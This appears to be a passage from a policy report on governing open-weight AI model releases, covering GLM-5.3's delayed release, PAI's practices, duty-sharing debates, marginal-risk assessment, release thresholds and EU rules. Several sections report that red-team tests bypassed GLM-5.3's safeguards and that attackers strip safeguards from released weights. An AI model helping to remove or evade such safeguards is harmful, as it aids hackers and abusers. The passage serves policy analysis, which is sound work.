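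How much this matters depends on how many people run models themselves, which Srikumar and colleagues said was unclear. The number may be small for the largest models. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the minimum for running that model at 217 GB, far beyond an ordinary laptop. Criminals can rent hardware, but that takes money and some skill. The evidence of harm from open models is strongest for image models, and many of these are much smaller and so easier to run locally, where monitoring is least likely to reach them.

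Even so, many people who want fake nude images use online tools, as the AI Forensics experiment on Hugging Face showed. Hosts could block many of these users. But a user banned by one company can look for another that runs the same weights, so one strict host will mostly send users elsewhere unless other hosts adopt similar rules.

### Staged release and GLM-5.3

The 2024 report described how a provider could give access in stages, first to trusted partners, then to more researchers and developers, and finally to the public. It didn't say how strong the evidence of safety should be before each stage, and it warned that weights could leak before the public release.

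Some technical methods fall between hosting a model and releasing its weights, such as keeping part of the model on the provider's servers while the rest runs on the user's machine. Casper and colleagues found that this slows the model down and that attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden part. For now, a provider mostly has to choose between running the model itself and releasing the weights.

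Z.ai faced that choice with GLM-5.3, which turned out to be unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. When the company announced the model on 14 August 2026, it held back the weights because these abilities had grown more than planned and it wanted to strengthen the safeguards, according to Cornelißen. ChinaTechNews' *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) says that trusted partners had access first. But its *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) says that subscribers to Z.ai's paid coding service could already use the model, so early access may have been less restricted than the first article suggests.

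Z.ai put the weights on Hugging Face on 28 August, after what IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) describes as two extra weeks of safety assessment. In the model card, which Cornelißen quotes, the company disclosed that the model had improved most at the later stages of an attack. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting flaws, the model scored 54.4, up from the previous version's 24.4.

Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5.3*, lists a custom licence that allows commercial use and fine-tuning. According to IT之家, the licence requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model to others as a service. This requirement could make a large cloud company more careful, but it doesn't apply to a small hosting company or a criminal gang.

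A month later Anthropic, a US competitor, published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. The researchers concluded that the release significantly increased the abilities available to malicious hackers, but acknowledged that it could help defenders too.

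Both companies had a commercial interest in the matter. Z.ai sold coding subscriptions and had launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan software for flaws, so publicity about the model's hacking skills also advertised its products. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with cheaper open ones, and it gains if customers and governments see open weights as dangerous. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model twelve days earlier, which supports Anthropic's view of the model's abilities.

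The bypass rates are embarrassing for Z.ai because it delayed the release to improve safety. They probably matter most for hosted versions and for attackers with little skill. Skilled attackers with the weights could have removed much better safeguards, so two more weeks of work on refusals was unlikely to stop them.

A delay can give defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tool. Z.ai said at the announcement that GLM-5.3 had found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects. Two weeks is very little time for maintainers to fix them and for users to install the fixes. Anthropic had restricted its Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders about five months before its report on GLM-5.3, and those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Anthropic could wait because it had no plan to publish the model's weights.

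*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This is evidence against predictions of immediate disaster, but weaker evidence that the release was safe, because less than six weeks had passed and investigators may struggle to tell which model an attacker ran in private.

### How the seven compare

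Nobody has tested the seven practices against each other, so the ranking below is a judgement based on the evidence above. Rank 1 is the most effective.

| Practice | Limits a deliberate misuser | Helps a careful developer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Filtering training data | 1 | 3 |
| Monitoring | 2 | 2 |
| Staged release | 3 | 4 |
| Built-in safeguards | 4 | 1 |
| Fingerprints and signatures | 5 | 6 |
| Labelling AI-generated content | 6 | 5 |
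| Licences | 7 | 7 |

Filtering ranks first against misuse, though narrowly, because it is the only one of the seven safeguards that has held up well against determined fine-tuning. It works only for technical knowledge that a provider can separate from useful knowledge, and monitoring by hosts may well do more against intimate images or hacking. Staged release stops nearly everyone from misusing the model until the weights are public, provided they don't leak, but it has no effect afterward. If a provider extended the staged period from two weeks to six months, there would be a good case for ranking it higher.

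Built-in safeguards rank highest for careful developers because they work from the first day and require almost nothing of them. Licences rank last in both columns, although they would be more useful to honest developers if hosting services displayed the original restrictions on every later version of a model.

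## How was the report received, and who disagrees with its approach?

Other researchers have mostly cited the report or borrowed from it. Few seem to have criticised it directly, perhaps because several likely critics gave input on it. The acknowledgements thank Rishi Bommasani, Aviv Ovadya and David Gray Widder, who have each co-written work that favours a different approach or points to a weakness in this one. The main disagreement, much of which predates the report, is over who should carry most of the burden when a company releases weights.

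### How others have used it

On the day the report came out, GitHub called it "an important step forward" and said it was beginning to consolidate best practices. GitHub had co-hosted the workshop, so its praise is weak evidence of the report's quality.

Five weeks later, the heads of PAI and Mozilla made a broader case for open AI in *Innovation & Safety Are Products of Open Source* (Finlay and Surman, 2024). They backed NTIA's newly published conclusions that the government should keep supporting open AI and collect better information for future decisions. They also asked for privacy protection, action against harmful synthetic media, and public investment in computing power and datasets. They didn't mention the July report or its 15 practices. Their claim that AI "must be built in the open" also shows much more enthusiasm for openness than PAI's advice to start frontier models with restricted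 access.

PAI applied the report's ideas to testing that October, in an online workshop with MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks. Participants wanted providers to test a model after its initial training, adapters to test it again after fine-tuning, and companies that build it into products to keep testing as it changes. According to PAI's *AI Safety in Practice*, they also wanted to keep some test questions secret so that developers couldn't train a model to pass them.

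The report's biggest use was in PAI's November 2024 revision of its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023). The revised guidance includes a checklist for open models that repeats the report's value-chain map and all 15 practices in largely the same words. The checklist omits the report's discussion of unsolved problems and its table labelled "initial workshop consensus", which contained question marks. PAI had presented these ideas as provisional in July. Four months later they were its standing advice to the industry, though the checklist adds no new evidence that they work.

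PAI's checklist for open models covers only models below the frontier tier. Its two checklists for frontier models cover restricted release and closed deployment, so a company that wanted to release frontier weights had no checklist to follow, as in 2023.

Outside PAI, researchers have found the report's map of actors more useful than its practices. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung adapted the map in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), a study at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. They extended it to closed models and dropped the separate row for application developers because they were interested in people who modify models, not those who use them unchanged. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues cited the report for its division of roles and its statement that nobody had defined risk thresholds for open release.

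Other works seem to only list the report among their references. They include the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio and colleagues, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). In the next edition of the safety report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give hosting platforms and application developers responsibilities similar to those PAI gave them. They don't name PAI there, but they cite sources by number, so they may still have drawn on its work.

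### Spreading duties along the chain

PAI and GitHub want each actor to do what its position allows. The best argument for this is that actors control different things. A model provider can filter training data but can't see how a clinic's chatbot behaves with patients, while the chatbot's developer can watch it but can't retrain the underlying model from scratch. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that risk management suffers when one party is responsible for it and another has practical control, citing software companies that have shifted the work of managing risk onto their users.

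The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, made a similar point when it asked the US standards agency NIST to cover the many actors in the value chain in its guidance on misuse. Both founders release open-weight models, so they would benefit if other companies took on more of the work of reducing misuse.

A long chain also makes it easy for everyone to assume someone else is responsible. Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for a 2023 paper and found that many didn't see the questions in responsible-AI guidelines as theirs to address, often thinking the work belonged to someone earlier or later in the chain. Srikumar and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that studies suggest complexity can lead to responsibility "falling through the cracks". They also accept that accountability may be simpler when one company controls a closed model from end to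 end, although outsiders then see less and the company has more power.

The report's remedy is better communication between actors and a list of who does what. The list helps, but seven of its 15 practices have two or three primary actors. Because the practices are voluntary, a provider and an application developer can each wait for the other to monitor misuse without breaking a rule.

### Starting with the original developer

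Williams and colleagues would begin with binding duties on the companies that train models. These companies are few and usually have the money and staff to reduce risks. Far more people modify models. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models by early 2025, and many seemed to be modified versions of others. A regulator could plausibly inspect a dozen large developers, but not everyone who has fine-tuned a model.

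Williams and colleagues also cite research on ways to improve a model after its initial training. Most of the techniques raised benchmark scores more than using five times the training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A developer that tests only the model it releases may therefore badly underestimate what people will soon be able to do with it.

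The duties they consider for original developers include:

- testing whether modifications could make the model more dangerous
- leaving a safety margin for improvements that others might make
- checking the identity of customers before letting them fine-tune
- limiting how much fine-tuning customers can do
- monitoring changes and withdrawing access from people who break the rules

The last three work only if the developer controls access. Williams and colleagues concede that many such duties "would be impractical for open models". A developer can still test a model and apply safety margins before it publishes the weights. But if the tests show that a modified version would be too dangerous, the developer has few options besides improving the training data or not releasing the weights.

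Williams and colleagues therefore sketch duties for modifiers too. These would apply only if the original model was already regulated and the modifier either had knowingly altered its safeguards significantly or had other reasons to think the new version might be unacceptably risky. The modifier would have to register with an authority and show either that the risk hadn't risen too far or that new safeguards dealt with it.

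Although a criminal is unlikely to register, the rule would let an authority act against someone who openly publishes a version with the safeguards removed, without having to prove that a particular user caused harm with it.

In March 2025, Williams and colleagues found verifiable cases of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", and they wanted regulators to watch for more cases before imposing duties on those who modify models. Researchers and journalists have since documented thousands of image models modified to depict real people. That strengthens the case for acting, but the proposed rule might not cover most of these models. It applies only to modified versions of regulated models, and regulators have concentrated on the most powerful general-purpose models, while many image models are small and specialised.

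### Holding back the most capable models

Some researchers think no division of duties would make the most capable models safe to release. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that some future models might be too dangerous for their developers to publish the weights, at least at first. They looked for other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as giving selected researchers access.

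Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, turned this into a system of tiers. Most models would stay open. A frontier model that crossed a safety threshold but was valuable to science would go only to researchers whose credentials the developer had checked, much as UK Biobank vets the scientists who use its health data. Others could experiment with the model in a "sandbox", a controlled environment where they can't get the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models might never be safe enough for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

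They argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence of safety, because a dangerous model might be public before anyone recognised the danger. This is a strong argument, because a company can't undo a release made six months too early, but if it waits six months too long, it can still provide most of the lost benefits later.

The weakness of tiers is that they only work if every capable developer uses them. Özcan and colleagues compare two models from mid-2025. Anthropic had flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's updated R1, which anyone could download, scored higher on general capability benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge that these benchmarks differ from Anthropic's risk tests, so R1 wasn't necessarily as useful to a weapons maker. They offer the comparison as a reason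 for common standards, but it also illustrates how little one company can achieve by restricting its model when others don't.

Restricting weights has other drawbacks. Some safety research requires direct access to a model's internals, and hospitals or security teams may need to run a model without sending data to an outside company. According to an updated version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations argued in July 2026 that open weights strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. Many of the signatories sell services around open models, but their point about dependence is reasonable.

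PAI's caution about frontier models puts it closer to this camp than Finlay and Surman's article suggests.

### Judging releases by marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, object to rules that make developers responsible for what others do with a model. They consider such rules difficult, "if not impossible", for open developers to meet. They would first assess how much risk open weights add in a particular case, then look for the best place to reduce it, which may be outside the model. An email filter, for example, can block a phishing message whether a person, a closed model or an open one wrote it.

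Their method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises. For fake nude images, an assessment might look like this:

| Step | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Specify the threat | Someone wants a fake nude picture of a person they know |
| Assess the risk without open models | A skilled person could already make one by hand with photo-editing software |
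| Assess existing defences | Laws, takedown requests and moderation help, mostly after the picture exists |
| Look for evidence of added risk | Strong: people share thousands of models for this purpose, while leading closed tools refuse |
| Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against | Very hard on a private computer, easier at hosting services, app stores and payment companies |
| State the uncertainties | Nobody knows how many such images come from models that people run themselves |

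The table gives good reason for hosts and app stores to act. The same method could justify taking no special measures against phishing if email filters catch machine-written messages as reliably as human-written ones. Kapoor and colleagues found the evidence incomplete or unsatisfactory for several kinds of misuse and asked for more research. They also complained that nobody had settled how developers and users of open models should divide responsibility for safety, a question PAI took up a few months later. The two approaches are fairly compatible, since assessing marginal risk can help decide which of the 15 practices deserve the most effort.

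The main problem with marginal risk is that the baseline changes as new models are released. Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2026 safety report that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one. If each company compares its new model with the most capable one already available, every release can look acceptable while the total risk grows.

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 shows how much a model's estimated risk depends on what it is compared with. When OpenAI tested the model's resistance to tampering, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's frontier closed model on practical biology knowledge relevant to weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight* (2026). Releasing the weights would have been a large increase in risk if only closed models had existed. But open-weight models from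 DeepSeek and Moonshot AI already performed comparably, so the added risk looked much smaller. OpenAI still concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities.

The method also depends on evidence that may come too late. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with existing tools. If regulators can act only on proven marginal risk, a developer has little reason to look for that risk before release.

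### When should a provider hold back?

All four approaches need a way to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. Srikumar and colleagues wrote that thresholds for this were "not yet articulated". They wanted researchers to work out which models need extra testing, what the tests should be and which results should make a provider pause. They noted that governments and companies had made shared thresholds a priority at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024.

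More than two years later, Tse and colleagues repeated the point that nobody had set thresholds, citing the 2024 report. That report can't show that nobody had set them since, but they also cite a United Nations scientific panel that called for shared thresholds in July 2026. Their own framework, written by the Chinese social enterprise Concordia AI with Z.ai, is an attempt to set such thresholds.

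The framework combines four factors. Three determine how dangerous a release is: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, and what it can do. The fourth is society's ability to prevent harm and recover from it, for example through better computer security or screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A release crosses the threshold when the danger exceeds that ability.

Tse and colleagues want providers to judge an open-weight model by the most dangerous version a well-resourced group could make from it. Such a group can remove the safeguards and publish the result, and ordinary users then only have to download it. An ability that would be acceptable in a closed model can therefore be unacceptable in an open one.

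The provider then places the model in one of three zones. A green model is acceptable even after someone removes its safeguards, so the provider can publish the weights. A yellow model needs restricted or staged release. A red model has crossed a "red line" for a danger such as hacking or biological weapons, and the provider suspends the release.

The green zone improves on PAI's guidance because a provider can test for it by removing the safeguards and measuring what the model can do. The yellow zone is less clear because staged release limits misuse only until the weights are public. Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of structured access but don't say which zone it belonged in.

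They also say that the capability threshold should be lower for open models, but not how much lower. Whether a model is acceptable also depends on how strong a society's defences are, yet a provider can't publish weights only to societies with strong defences. The cautious reading is that the limit should be based on the least prepared country's defences, which would rule out many more releases. Z.ai has a clear commercial interest in a looser reading.

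### Modifiers under EU law

The EU AI Act comes closest to the approach that Williams and colleagues prefer. It places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, companies that build AI systems and organisations that use those systems, but the rules for models fall mainly on the original provider. According to Tse and colleagues, the provider of an open model powerful enough to pose "systemic risk" must evaluate it, test it against attacks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

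Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Few people will reach that level, because fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of that computing power. A few months before the guidelines came out, Williams and colleagues reported that the EU AI Office expected the rules to cover very few modifiers.

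This spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but computing power is a poor measure of the danger here, because removing a model's safeguards takes very little. A person who publishes an "uncensored" version of a powerful model would normally fall far below the one-third threshold, although the broader wording about systemic risk might still cover them. The rule Williams and colleagues sketched would cover that person explicitly, since it depends on whether the modifier knowingly altered the safeguards.

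### How far open models trail closed ones

Withholding a model's weights gives defenders more time if other open models are far behind. In 2024, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, according to Özcan and colleagues. Epoch later estimated the gap at six months to a year. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues also put it at less than a year, and researchers were still using the same range that August.

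These later figures come from Epoch's 2025 work, so the gap in December 2026 could be somewhat wider or narrower. They also average many benchmarks, and the gap for a particular danger, such as hacking, may be quite different. If the gap is still a year or less, then by the end of 2027 people will probably be able to download models as capable as the best closed models of late 2026, unless developers keep the weights private.
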